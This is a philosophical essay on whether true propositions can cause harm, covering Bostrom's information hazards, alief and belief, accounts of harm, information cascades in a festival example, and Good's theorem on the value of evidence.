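# Can a true proposition be harmful? Truth, belief and the consequences of information

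## Propositions, information, belief, fear and harm

Whether a true proposition can be harmful is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, belief and their relation to truth. It also involves ethics, which considers what harm is, and metaphysics, which considers what kind of thing a proposition is. The idea that some truths are dangerous is old and common. Myths and novels about forbidden knowledge depend on it, and so do the practices of ordinary institutions. Courts keep some matters from juries, firms guard trade secrets, and medical researchers don't tell patients whether they got the placebo. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), lists many such practices and defines an "information hazard" as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

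People who talk about dangerous truths tend to conflate several things. One of Bostrom's examples is a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home. The example involves a fact (the money is in a certain drawer), a message (somebody let it slip), the burglar's belief, the use he makes of it and, if the family finds out that he knows, their fear. Someone who calls the truth about the money harmful might mean any of these. But they can easily occur separately, since the money may have been in that drawer for ten years before anybody was harmed.

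### What a proposition is, and why it causes nothing

A proposition is the content of a statement or belief. Suppose a driver thinks that the bridge ahead is out, a policeman shouts it at her, and a roadside sign has it in French. The thought, the shout and the sign all have the same proposition as their content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines propositions as the things that different people can share when they believe or doubt the same thing, and as the primary bearers of truth and falsity. This definition excludes the shout, which belongs to one man at one moment. It also excludes the fact, the gap in the road, because a gap cannot be false and what the policeman shouted could have been. The driver's belief is about the bridge, and the proposition is what she believes. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Propositions* gives the example of someone who believes that Ford pardoned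 Nixon, whose belief is about Ford and Nixon, not about a proposition. Information is the meaningful content that a message or signal carries, though philosophers dispute whether false content counts.

Philosophers who accept that there are propositions usually take them to be abstract, as numbers are. The reasoning goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. If the number 17 were an idea in somebody's mind, each person would have a different 17, and two people doing the same sum would not be thinking about the same number (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Abstract Objects*, 2001). In 1918 Frege treated what sentences express in the same way, placing it in a "third realm" apart from the physical world and consciousness. On Burge's reading in *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm* (1992), Frege held that these contents are outside space and time and have no effects, whereas the act of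 thinking one of them happens at a particular time.

In the usual example, John is thinking about Pythagoras' theorem, somebody asks what is on his mind, and he answers. His thinking about the theorem is one of the causes of his answer, but the theorem itself is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that this point needs more work, since the theorem surely takes part in what happened in some sense, and nobody has quite explained how its part differs from a rock's part in breaking a window. Juvshik (2018), in *Abstract Objects, Causal Efficacy, and Causal Exclusion*, also complains that philosophers assume abstract things are causally inert far more often than they argue for it. The paper argues that wherever an abstract thing seems to have an effect, some concrete instance of it already accounts for that effect, leaving nothing for the abstract thing to cause.

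Julian Dodd, a philosopher of music, is one of the few who hold that abstract works have effects. He argues that they have them through their instances, so a film causes a riot when a screening of it does. Juvshik replies that the screening caused the riot and that saying the film did is only a way of talking. The dispute makes little difference to harmful truths, because even on Dodd's view a film causes things only through its screenings, so explaining the riot still requires identifying the screening. Nominalists, who deny that abstract objects exist, reach the same conclusion more directly, since on their view there is no proposition to do harm. "A harmful truth" must therefore be short for a harmful fact, message, belief, emotion or use.

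### The bridge ahead is out

An example helps distinguish propositions, information, belief, fear and harm. A driver is on a country road at night with a river ahead of her, and the proposition is "the bridge ahead is out".

| | She believes it | She does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **True: the bridge is out** | She stops | She falls |
| **False: the bridge is standing** | She takes a needless detour | She drives across and nothing happens |

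All four cells contain the same proposition. The outcomes differ because the bridge differs, or the driver's mind does, or both.

A fact can harm someone who doesn't believe it. The driver who falls may be confident that the bridge is sound or may never have thought about it, but the gap in the road has the same effect on the car. A false belief can also cause harm. The driver who turns back from a sound bridge loses half an hour because she believes it has collapsed. Bostrom's term excludes her case because it covers only true information.

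A belief, unlike a gap, affects what happens on the road only through what the driver does. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true, and the table is based on the assumption that the driver's beliefs determine what she does. They usually do, but *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, by Schwitzgebel, describes an exception. A man called Ben learns by email that a bridge on his route is closed, and sees at once that he will have to go another way. The next day he drives towards the closed bridge, remembering the email only when the bridge comes into view, and the day after that he does the same thing again. Philosophers disagree about how to describe Ben's state of mind while he is driving, but on any description he received a true message, accepted it, and still drove his usual route out of habit.

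Knowledge requires more than true belief. A driver might misread a sign for another road and conclude that the bridge ahead of her is out. If the bridge happens to be out that night, her belief is true but isn't knowledge. She still stops before the gap, so her true belief prevents the fall as well as knowledge would have.

### Fear without the belief

Fear is an emotion about a bad outcome that might come. It can follow belief, as when the driver fears the river because she thinks there is nothing over it, but it can also occur without a matching belief. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, gives the example of a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway that opened at the Grand Canyon in March 2007, reaching 70 feet out from the rim, some 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. People walk out on it and are terrified. A newspaper reporter watched one woman grip the glass side with one hand and a guard's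 arm with the other, afraid to move towards the transparent middle. Yet Gendler argues that the visitors who do stride out believe wholeheartedly that the floor will hold. They would say so if asked and would bet on it, and nobody would step out over such a drop with even a small doubt about the floor.

Gendler reaches her explanation of the fear by ruling out others. The visitor is not putting on a show for other people. She is not deceiving herself either, because a self-deceiver resists admitting what she really believes, and this visitor readily says that the glass is safe. Doubt doesn't explain the fear, because people who take a gamble feel relief when it succeeds, and Gendler finds no such relief in similar cases. Charles, a filmgoer she borrows from the philosopher Kendall Walton, shrieks when a green slime on the screen turns towards him, but he does not leave the cinema thinking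 he was lucky that the slime stayed on the screen. Nor has the visitor forgotten that the floor is solid, since she would then do much more than hesitate.

The remaining route from sight to movement bypasses the belief. The sight of a cliff edge triggers anxiety and movements of retreat, which compete with the visitor's intention to keep walking. Gendler calls the state responsible an "alief", an automatic, associative response that can conflict with the person's beliefs.

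The woman clutching the guard is probably the weakest evidence for this, since real doubt could equally explain her refusal to go further. The people who walked to the middle and shook are much harder to explain that way. One can accept that fear and belief are separate, which is what matters for harmful truths, without accepting aliefs as a new kind of mental state. A terrified visitor suffers for a few minutes although she is in no danger and believes nothing false. Belief can also occur without fear, as when a driver reads the sign, believes it and calmly turns round.

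### Harm

On the most widely held account of harm, an event harms a person overall if and only if, roughly, she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. Carlson (2018) states this account in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* before attacking it. The account applies to events and actions, and a proposition is neither. It makes no sense to ask how the driver would have fared had the proposition "the bridge ahead is out" not occurred. One can ask how she would have fared had it not been true, but that is a question about the bridge. So even someone with no opinion about abstract objects has to conclude that something other than the proposition did the harm.

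By this test, both the collapse and her ignorance of it harmed the driver who fell. She would have been better off if the bridge had not collapsed, or if she had believed that it had collapsed. This is one reason two people can agree about everything that happened on the road and still disagree over whether to blame the fact or the ignorance. The collapse also harmed the driver who stopped in time, since she is now on the wrong side of a river, but her belief benefited her enormously.

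Something can harm a person in one respect and still benefit them on balance, as when someone breaks a man's leg while saving his life. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* describes a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The twisted ankle is a harm, but the goal and the bonus pay may leave her better off overall. Similarly, if there had been a pile-up on the far side of the sound bridge, the driver's false belief would have delayed her by half an hour but spared her a crash. The visitors on the glass walkway find their fear unpleasant, but some like the experience enough to buy the souvenir photograph. Saying that a truth "harmed" someone, without specifying whether in one respect or on balance, leaves out most of what a listener would want to know.

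The test has a well-known difficulty with harms that would have happened anyway. Suppose one man punches another and breaks his nose, but the victim would otherwise have been hit in the face with a baseball bat, which is worse. By the test, the punch was a benefit, which hardly anyone will accept. Johansson and Risberg (2019), in *The preemption problem*, examined recent attempts to repair the account and argued that none of them works. Disclosures are especially prone to this problem because other people could usually find the same fact. If a tactless colleague tells a man that he is about to lose his job, and the manager would have told him more brutally an hour later, the test implies that the colleague benefited him.

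Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* gives a case that concerns a belief. Robin is in intense pain, and an all-knowing being therefore believes that he is. If the being had lacked that belief, it would have been because Robin was not in pain. Robin would then have been better off, so by the test the belief harms him. This is absurd, because the pain hurts Robin and the belief only reflects it. Johansson and Risberg prefer to say that an event harms someone when it adversely affects her well-being. This gives the right verdict on Robin, on the colleague and on the punch, but it explains less, as they more or less concede. The comparison with what would otherwise have happened is still the more useful tool for most cases, provided one checks that no other cause would have done the same damage, and that the belief had some effect and was not merely accurate.

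### Three answers

In the table, a true belief never leaves the driver worse off than she would have been without it. Bostrom holds that true information can still cause harm, as it does when it reaches the burglar. A rival view is that harm in general comes from ignorance and error, not from truth, since the fall and the wasted detour both result from a mismatch between the driver's belief and the road. A third view is that consequences depend on what people believe, whether or not it is true. In the left-hand column, for example, the driver abandons her route whether or not the bridge is out.

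## The view that true information can do harm

Bostrom's paper argues that true information sometimes harms people, in more ways than they tend to notice. This claim is much weaker than the line from Ecclesiastes that headed a 2009 draft, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow", which the published version drops. Bostrom thinks nearly everyone starts with a presumption in favour of knowledge, including many people who obstruct it. A creationist who campaigns against teaching evolution, for example, believes the theory is false, so he doesn't think he is asking anyone to conceal a truth.

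### What counts as an information hazard

In Bostrom's definition, the risk arises from the spread of true information. Telling and learning are events, so the definition does not require a proposition to cause anything. It also covers information that hasn't spread yet, such as a formula in a safe that a thief might open. The person who learns the information need not be the one who suffers, as in the burglar example. In *What are information hazards?*, a blog post written to clear up misuses of the term, Convergence Analysis complains that some people apply it only to knowledge that hurts the knower.

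A hazard is a risk, so it can exist even if no harm follows. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a paper on a technology that looks dangerous and later turns out to be safe. Publishing the paper still creates a hazard, given what people know at the time. In the comments under the post, its author adds that the risk is of some harm, even if the information does more good than harm overall. Convergence Analysis can therefore call information hazardous and still favour publishing it.

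Whether information is a hazard also depends on whose interests are at stake. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the information harms him by getting him arrested. Bostrom does not count this as a risk if the arrest is a good thing, though he allows that it is a risk from the criminal's point of view.

He leaves out false information because the ways it does harm are mostly obvious. A patient may take a carcinogenic drug because somebody told her it was safe, or refuse a safe one because somebody told her it caused cancer. He also leaves out utterances that do harm through the act they perform, such as giving an order. When a dictator proclaims "Invade that country!", he starts a war, but the order is neither true nor false, and the soldiers march because he has given it. In practice, harm from an order can be hard to separate from harm from true information, since anyone who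 hears the order also learns that the dictator has given it. If a newspaper in the threatened country printed that fact and readers hurt each other in a rush for the border, the report would count as a hazard although the order does not. The analysis also assumes that there are truths and that people sometimes know them.

### The form in which information arrives

Bostrom classifies information hazards in two ways, by the form in which the information is transmitted and by its effect. He lists six forms, including data and ideas. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is hazardous as data. The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb is hazardous even without a blueprint, because a competent team could work out the details. A successful test also shows other countries that the work is worth attempting.

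Drawing attention to an idea can do harm even when the idea is already known, because it can help an adversary who has too many options to search through. Attempts to suppress an idea may also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, in his opinion a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Information can also pass through imitation, as when someone picks up the habits of a bad role model without meaning to. Others may also draw conclusions about a person from what she says or does, so able researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because working on it would make them look like cranks too.

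The sixth form is the manner of presentation. A vivid account of a great wine may set back a recovering alcoholic who could have read the same facts in a plain catalogue without harm. The two texts can express the same propositions, so the difference in their effect must come from the wording. At least in this case, it is a mistake to say that the truth about the wine harmed him.

### From information to harm

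Most of the paper concerns effects. The simplest is that information strengthens an adversary. The burglar is one example, and Bostrom takes a larger one from military research. A country develops a new weapon, its enemy learns the design through spies or by watching it in use, and in the next war the enemy uses the weapon against it. The other party doesn't have to be hostile. A job applicant may lose a post simply because a rival knew more.

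Information can also harm the person who has it by making it harder to commit to a course of action. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, though each would rather lose than crash. Bostrom imagines a game theorist who has himself blindfolded. He can't judge the distance between the cars, so he can't reliably swerve at the last moment. His opponent sees this, concludes that only she can prevent a crash, and gives way. If the blindfold slipped and she noticed, he would regain true information about the distance but lose his advantage, because she could wait for him to swerve.

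But suppose the blindfold has a hole in it and she doesn't know. He then has the benefit of the threat and can still save himself if it fails. So her belief that he can see, rather than his sight itself, loses him the game. Bostrom describes a similar dependence in a footnote about nuclear threats. One power threatens to create a crisis that might escalate into war. If its rival knows that the first power knows how it would behave in such a crisis, the rival can reason that a government certain to launch would hardly risk the crisis at all. The rival can therefore take the threat as a sign that no missiles will follow, and is less likely to give in.

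Blackmail is a clearer case of harm through one's own knowledge, since a blackmailer can extort nothing from his victim until she learns that he has damaging information about her. People can also be targeted for what they know. After Stalin's wife Nadezhda Alliluyeva apparently killed herself in 1932, officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors declined to sign the false certificate, and a court later condemned them to death, supposedly on unrelated charges.

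Other hazards work by changing what people expect of one another. An honest and trusting person tends to do well where corruption is rare but to be exploited where it is common. Accurate news that bribery is more common than people supposed could therefore lead some honest people to start paying bribes, which would make bribery more common still. Bostrom calls this a norm hazard. Insurance depends on shared ignorance. If buyers and insurers both knew exactly who would fall ill, the healthy would not buy cover, and the sick could get it only at a premium higher than the payout. The arrangement would collapse even if nobody deceived anyone or knew more than anyone else, because selfish people agree to pay for the unlucky only while they don't know whether they will be unlucky themselves.

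Some harms from true information depend on biased minds. Someone who already overrates himself may treat a good score in a trivia quiz as proof of his brilliance and end up with a worse estimate of his abilities, even though the score is real evidence of something. Even learning about biases can backfire, since it gives clever people objections to any evidence they dislike. Bostrom's other examples include a believer who obeys scripture to the letter and a wheel of fortune that sways people's guesses. Information can also do harm by making beliefs more accurate, if it removes a useful bias. Entrepreneurs and inventors may overestimate their chances of success, and if society gains from their attempts, it could lose by telling them the real odds.

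The last way true information can do harm is by reducing well-being directly, without influencing a decision. When Bostrom's father missed an important football match because of work, he would avoid the news so that he could watch the repeat without knowing the result. Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the match live, could never resist dropping hints, and the father would guess who had won. This true information spoiled the match for him even though he did nothing with it. The paper's gravest example is a dying mother who might be told that her son has been killed. Bostrom distinguishes these psychological effects from the possibility that having certain knowledge is itself bad for a person, whether or not it upsets her. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, someone who wants not to know about her parents' sex life is worse off for finding out, even if she takes it calmly.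 Someone who thinks that only experiences matter to well-being can ignore this second kind of harm.

Bostrom's list also includes the failure and misuse of computer systems, and the risks of progress in general. Research in quantum and particle physics laid the foundations for the atomic bomb, although most of the physicists did not enter the field to make weapons.

### Getting lost on the way to a festival

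The paper's most precise example is in a footnote. Hundreds of rock fans are driving to the Glastonbury music festival in England, but vandals have wrecked the signs at a junction. Each driver dimly remembers which way to turn, and has a 2/3 probability of being right. Each can see which way the cars ahead turned, but can't tell what their drivers remembered.

The first two cars turn right, but the third driver remembers that the festival is to the left. Bostrom has him compare the chance that his own memory is wrong, 1/3, with the chance that both cars ahead went wrong, 1/9, and turn right as well. This is the correct decision, but the comparison overstates the case for it. If a driver who finds the evidence balanced follows his own memory, the second driver must have remembered "right", so the third has two memories of "right" and one of "left". The probability of that combination is 2/3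 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27 if the festival is to the right, and 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27 if it is to the left. Turning right is therefore twice as likely to be correct as turning left, and the third driver still has a 1/3 chance of going wrong.

The fourth driver can learn nothing from the third, who would have turned right whatever he remembered. She is in the same position he was in, and so is everyone behind her, so from the third car onwards the drivers' memories are of no use to anyone. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey by economists including three of the theory's originators, defines an information cascade as a situation in which people do best to ignore their own private information.

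Bostrom puts the chance that all the fans get lost at 1/9, the probability that the first two drivers both err. But there are other ways to end up with a wrong cascade. The first two cars take different roads with probability 4/9, in which case they cancel out and the third driver is where the first one was. The process starts again with the third and fourth cars, and continues until some pair agrees. Any given pair agrees on the wrong road with probability 1/9 and on the correct road with probability 4/9, so the chance that the first pair to agree is wrong is

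(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

In those cases nearly everyone ends up lost, except for a few early drivers, one from each pair that split. Hino, Irie and colleagues (2015) reach the same result in *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* by treating the lead of one choice over the other as a random walk that stops when the lead reaches two. The probability of a wrong cascade depends on what drivers do when the evidence is balanced. If they toss a coin instead of following their own memory, the probability is 2/7, according to the general formula in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues.

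Now suppose that thick fog stops drivers from seeing the car in front. Each follows her own memory, and about two thirds take the correct road. With 300 cars, about 200 arrive, and the chance that fewer than half do is negligible. Bostrom also assumes that the organisers cancel the festival if all the fans get lost, and that once the music starts, lost fans can follow the sound to find their way. Suppose the organisers would also cancel if only a handful of fans arrived. Then everybody is better off without the true information about the other cars, because practically all the fans get there in fog, whereas in clear weather they get there about four times in five.

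The fog looks much less attractive without the music.

| What a driver can observe | Chance that a late car takes the correct road | Chance that the festival takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fog) | 2/3 | Almost 1 |
| Which way the cars ahead turned | About 4/5 | About 4/5 |
| What all the drivers ahead remembered | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

A driver late in the queue is more likely to take the correct road in clear weather than in fog. Fog gives the better overall result only because the music rescues the minority who err separately, and can't rescue anyone if almost the whole crowd errs together. If drivers could call out what they remembered, as in the last row, the evidence would keep accumulating and later drivers would almost certainly choose correctly. Bostrom says elsewhere in the paper that partial information is sometimes the danger, and that the remedy may then be to provide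 more.

Another case from the theory of cascades gives Bostrom stronger support, because it doesn't depend on the music. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that an extra signal never makes someone who chooses alone worse off on average. When people watch one another, however, a public announcement only slightly more accurate than their private information can leave later choosers worse off. Suppose that the local radio truthfully reports which way one steward remembers, and that stewards' memories are right 68 per cent of the time. The first driver trusts the steward slightly more than himself, so he follows the broadcast whatever he remembers. His turn therefore reveals nothing about his own memory, and the second driver and everyone after him also follow the broadcast. Late drivers now take the correct road 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent without the broadcast. The report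 was true and every driver responded to it sensibly, yet most of them are worse off, although a report from a much more reliable steward would have helped them.

Experiments suggest that people form cascades but leave them more often than the theory predicts. In the usual design, subjects take turns guessing which of two urns the experimenter has chosen, after each has privately seen the colour of one ball drawn from it. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, found that people often followed earlier guesses as the theory predicts, but their queues were only six people long. Goeree and colleagues ran longer queues with students in California. When the ball's colour indicated the correct urn two times in three, the theory predicted an unbroken cascade in practically every queue of 40 people, but they observed unbroken cascades in only 8 of 60 queues.

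Most of those who broke a cascade had seen a ball that contradicted it, so a break gave the people behind them some evidence. In the 40-person queues at this accuracy, 20 per cent of the wrong cascades that broke were replaced by a correct one, whereas only 1.3 per cent of the correct ones were replaced by a wrong one. A few stubborn fans might therefore save some of the cars behind them, but they would often fail, because the other 80 per cent of broken wrong cascades formed again on the wrong urn. Hino and colleagues ran queues of 33 to 63 students who could see how many people had already chosen each urn, and the average share of correct guesses was higher than the accuracy of a single ball in almost all conditions. So watching others usually helps, and it is harmful overall in Bostrom's example only because of the special features of his festival.

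### What a typology can establish

The paper lists ways in which information can do harm, but Bostrom concedes at the outset that he will not try to determine how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He says that anyone who wanted to draw conclusions about policy would have to do so. His aim is to point out types of risk that people overlook and to name them. He gives the example of genetic tests that destroy a health insurance market, but says in a footnote that so extreme an outcome is unrealistic. He also argues that a strong commitment to truth-seeking requires people to investigate whether some knowledge is harmful, and to report what they find.

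This is a good reply to somebody who holds that true information never does harm, since one sound example refutes a claim about all cases. But it doesn't cover Bostrom's claim that some types of hazard are unduly neglected relative to their significance, which is hard to know without some estimate of that significance. He ends by calling information hazards "ubiquitous, potentially serious, and often non-obvious". The catalogue supports "ubiquitous" in the sense that such hazards can arise in almost any part of life, but not in the sense that they are frequent, because many of the entries are thought experiments and some of the real ones are as minor as a spoiled football match.

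Another problem is the breadth of the category. One reader of the post by Convergence Analysis worried that the concept would become vacuous if all basic research counted as an information hazard. Bostrom comes close to counting it that way when he mentions that medical and agricultural advances that reduce infant mortality might contribute to overpopulation. The post proposes to keep the term for cases where there is a specific reason to expect a risk, and to use "potential information hazard" for the rest. The restriction is sensible, but applying it requires judging how likely the harm is, and the typology doesn't help with that.

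Bostrom leaves open whether more knowledge makes people safer, and allows that the best bet may be that it is good on average. He thinks the right response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and because the benefits of information may be so large that society still spends too little on acquiring it. Where a response is necessary, there are alternatives to censorship. Someone who fears spoilers can stop reading reviews, and a government can fund health care for everyone so that unequal knowledge of health risks does not ruin an insurance market. Bostrom also warns that policies of secrecy have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders value access to secrets as a source of status and power.

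### Two responses, and a reason for never making exceptions

The paper closes with two possible responses and leaves the choice open. The first is that universities should qualify their devotion to truth. A motto like Harvard's "Veritas" would then look naive and reckless, and people would ask which fields of research to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to impede. Since scholars tend to favour their own fields, outsiders would take part in these decisions.

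The second response is to remain committed to free inquiry, because the pursuit of knowledge has brought great benefits and attempts to control it are dangerous. People who take this view can accept every example in the catalogue, since they need only claim that a general policy of openness leaves people better off on balance.

Bostrom suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for the second response, refusing all exceptions, is itself an information hazard. Norms of truth-seeking and honest reporting are valuable but fragile, and people put them at risk when they permit themselves convenient exceptions or readily excuse them in others. The mechanism is the same as with corruption. People are honest partly because they expect others to be honest, and true information about other people's lapses can weaken that expectation. Someone who defends absolute openness on this ground therefore accepts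 that true information can do harm.

She could defend it without accepting this, for instance by arguing instead that people have a right to the truth or that censors can't be trusted. The argument from fragile norms is also somewhat awkward for her. If the damage comes from news of the exceptions, the argument counts against exceptions that people are likely to discover, and gives her a reason to keep quiet about any that have already occurred.

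## The view that harm comes from ignorance and error, not from truth

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who taught in Greece around the start of the second century, held that people's judgments about things, not the things themselves, disturb them. In the *Handbook*, he argues that if death itself were terrible, it would have seemed so to Socrates, who met it calmly, so the terror must come from the judgment that death is terrible. Epictetus also believed that nothing outside a person's own character is really good or bad for her. On this view, anyone who grieves over lost money or health suffers because of a mistaken judgment.

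The Stoic argument needs both the doctrine that judgments disturb people and the Stoic theory of value. Most people think that hail is bad for the farmer whose crop it destroys. If they are right, the farmer's judgment that something bad has happened is true, and it still upsets him. Without the Stoic theory of value, the doctrine applies to true judgments as much as to false ones, so it supports the view that consequences depend on belief at least as well as the view that error does the harm. Gendler's visitors are an exception even to the doctrine about judgments, because they trembled on a glass floor they judged to be safe.

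In *Focusing* (1978, excerpted in *Quotations*, a selection of his remarks), the philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin wrote, "What is true is already so. Owning up to it doesn't make it worse." He added that people can bear the truth because they are already bearing it.

Nobody would dispute the first sentence, and the second is also correct if "it" is the fact. A man who opens a letter from his bank does not increase his debt by reading it. But that doesn't settle how reading it will affect him. He might arrange to repay the money, or he might panic and borrow more at a worse rate. The remark about bearing the truth has a similar gap. It fits someone with an undiagnosed illness, who is already living with the symptoms, but not someone whose savings vanished this morning in a fraud she hasn't heard of, because she has not yet had to bear the loss.

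Gendlin was thinking of feelings that people refuse to acknowledge. Elsewhere in the selection he says that such a feeling stays the same for years while a person shuts it out, and changes once she lets herself feel it. So he too thinks that acknowledging a truth has effects. He expects good effects, and in therapy he may well be right. But that is a claim about what happens to patients, and it doesn't follow from the fact that what is true is already so. A defender of truth therefore needs a separate argument about the effects of learning it.

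### Why free evidence is worth having

The best argument of this kind is I. J. Good's theorem that a rational person never loses, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before choosing. Good, a British statistician, published a short proof in 1967. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* restates the proof and describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version of it. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) points out that Hosiasson published another forerunner in 1931.

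The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that someone must choose between acts A and B, and that a piece of evidence will turn out in one of two ways, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Let a₁ and b₁ be the expected utilities of A and B if it turns out the first way, and a₂ and b₂ their expected utilities if it turns out the second way. If she chooses now, she can expect the larger of

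p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₂ and p·b₁ + (1 − p)·b₂.

If she waits, she will pick whichever act is better in the light of the evidence, so she can expect

p·max(a₁, b₁) + (1 − p)·max(a₂, b₂).

Since max(a₁, b₁) is at least a₁ and max(a₂, b₂) is at least a₂, waiting is worth at least as much as choosing A now. The same is true of B, so waiting is worth at least as much as the better of the two. Informally, this is because she can look at the evidence and then do what she would have done anyway. Waiting is strictly better if both results are possible and A would be the better act on one and B on the other.

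The driver on the country road shows how large the gain can be. Suppose a direct crossing is worth 10 to her, the detour 6, and a fall into the river −90, and she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the bridge is out. Driving on has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, so without more information she takes the detour and gets 6. If she can first read a completely reliable sign, she will cross nine times in ten and take the detour otherwise, which is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The difference, 3.6, is the value of the information. It is also how much utility she can expect to lose through ignorance, which gives a precise sense to the idea that ignorance does the harm.

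Evidence can be useful without settling the question. Suppose there is no sign, only a man at the roadside who is right four times in five, whatever the state of the bridge. If he says the bridge is out, she should take the detour, and if he says it is standing, she should now drive on. In 100 such nights she can expect to cross safely 72 times, take the detour 26 times and fall twice. That averages 6.96 a night, so asking him is worth 0.96. If she hadn't asked, she would have taken the detour every night and never fallen. But both falls happen because she believes a false report, as a defender of truth would expect.

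### Harry's flight

The American philosopher Stephen Stich poses a harder case, in which a genie offers to rebuild people's minds so that they form more true beliefs. He argues that people would accept only if they thought true beliefs desirable in themselves or as a means to something else, and he claims that for most people they are neither.

In *The Value of Truth*, Loewer (1993) reports and replies to an example from Stich. Harry knows that his morning flight leaves at either eight or nine, and he believes that it leaves at nine. It actually leaves at eight, so he misses it, and the plane crashes. If he had believed the truth, he would have been on board. Stich adds that one can define a property that is just like truth except that it belongs to the belief that the plane leaves at nine. Harry would do better with beliefs that have this property than with true beliefs, and one could define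 a similar property for anyone else whom a truth would harm.

Loewer answers that a belief has value in the way a gamble does. Suppose a player wins $1,000 if a card drawn at random is anything but an ace, and loses $1,000 if it is an ace. This is a good bet, and it was still a good bet if an ace turns up. The opposite bet would have paid on that occasion, but choosing it beforehand would have been foolish. Harry's true belief about the departure time is like the first bet, with much better odds. To put illustrative numbers on it, let catching the flight be worth 100, missing it 0 and death −1,000,000, and let the chance of a crash be one in 10 million. The true belief is then worth about

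100 − 1,000,000/10,000,000 = 99.9.

The risk of death takes only a tenth of a point off its value, and the false belief is worth nothing.

In Loewer's own figures, the plane is far more dangerous, but knowing the truth is still better on average. Harry can leave home at seven, in time for a flight at eight or nine, or at eight, in time only for a flight at nine. He thinks the flight is equally likely to depart at either time, and the eight o'clock plane has a 2 per cent chance of crashing. A safe flight is worth 10, or 11 with the extra hour at home. Missing the plane is worth 8 and dying is worth 0.

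| What Harry believes about the time | If the plane leaves at eight | If it leaves at nine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 9.8 | 11 | 10.4 |
| He is undecided, and leaves at seven to be safe | 9.8 | 10 | 9.9 |
| The opposite of the truth | 8 | 10 | 9.0 |

(Loewer prints 8.9 for the last average, but his utilities give 9.0.) To make the bottom row possible, Loewer has to suppose that Harry chooses a method of forming false beliefs and then forgets that he chose it, because someone who knew that his method always led to the wrong answer would believe the opposite.

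The calculation shows that Harry is right to check the departure time, but not that a true belief about it would have been harmless. Loewer agrees that a true belief can be disastrous. By the usual test of harm, this one would have harmed Harry a great deal, because without it he would have lived.

A defender of truth can reply that Harry would have died of ignorance, because he didn't know that the plane was going to crash. Taking away his true belief about the time would save him, but so would adding a true belief about the crash. For a person who chooses alone, there is always some such addition. If she knows everything that bears on her choice and reasons correctly, she will always pick the best act available in the actual circumstances, and no false belief could lead her to a better one. So when a truth leads a lone chooser to a bad decision, one can always blame the truths she lacked.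 But real people never know everything that bears on a choice. They learn truths a few at a time, and one that would be harmless if they knew the rest may be fatal by itself.

Loewer notes a further limit, which is that the theorem uses the chooser's own probabilities, and these may be badly wrong. Suppose that Harry would have left at eight and missed his flight if he hadn't checked the time, and that the eight o'clock plane, unknown to him, has an even chance of crashing. Checking then takes him from a missed flight worth 8 to a gamble worth 5. Loewer admits that people could be in Harry's position all the time, but he thinks experience is strong evidence against it. Travellers who look up accurate timetables catch more trains, and doctors who run tests before treating patients get better results. He adds that if people had usually been in situations like Harry's, they would not have survived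 long enough to invent aeroplanes. This is a reasonable argument that truth is generally useful, but it allows for many exceptions.

### Conditions of the theorem

Philosophers who defend true belief, including Michael Lynch, often say that it is good "other things being equal". Lynch concedes that some dangerous truths may not be worth pursuing. *Truths are Valuable, Truth isn't* (auf der Straße, 2013) calls the qualification a fig leaf. Unless Lynch specifies which things must be equal, he can dismiss any counterexample as a case where they weren't. Good's theorem is less open to this objection because its conditions can be identified from the proof. The utilities a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ must be the same whether or not the agent looks at the evidence, she must respond to the evidence correctly, and looking must be free.

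Sometimes finding out about a thing changes it. Skyrms takes an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Abbott keeps asking whether it is dry, and Costello finally says he knows it is because he lit it earlier to check, which used up the match.

More often the utilities change because other people react. In the game of chicken, driving straight becomes a terrible option for the blindfolded driver once his opponent notices that he can see. Game theorists generally hold that extra information can't hurt someone choosing alone but can hurt a player whose opponents know she has it.

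The proof also treats beliefs only as guides to choice. Bad news can hurt someone without bearing on any decision, and the four utilities don't include that distress. A belief can also affect how well an act turns out. Lynch describes a climber with no talent who thinks he can reach a summit. He is likely to get further than one who judges his chances more accurately. Correcting him would leave him with the same options but make one of them go worse.

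Some learners handle evidence badly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who firmly believes that his captor is about to put a worm into his brain that will make him take every experimental result for its opposite. He also imagines a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusions from the evidence and then picks the worst act. In a more realistic case, Ulysses expects the sirens' song to persuade him that the rocks are safe, and he doesn't regard this change of mind as learning. Even supposing that he will later be almost certain the rocks are harmless, he now thinks they are dangerous, so he arranges not to hear the song or, failing that, not to be able to act on it.

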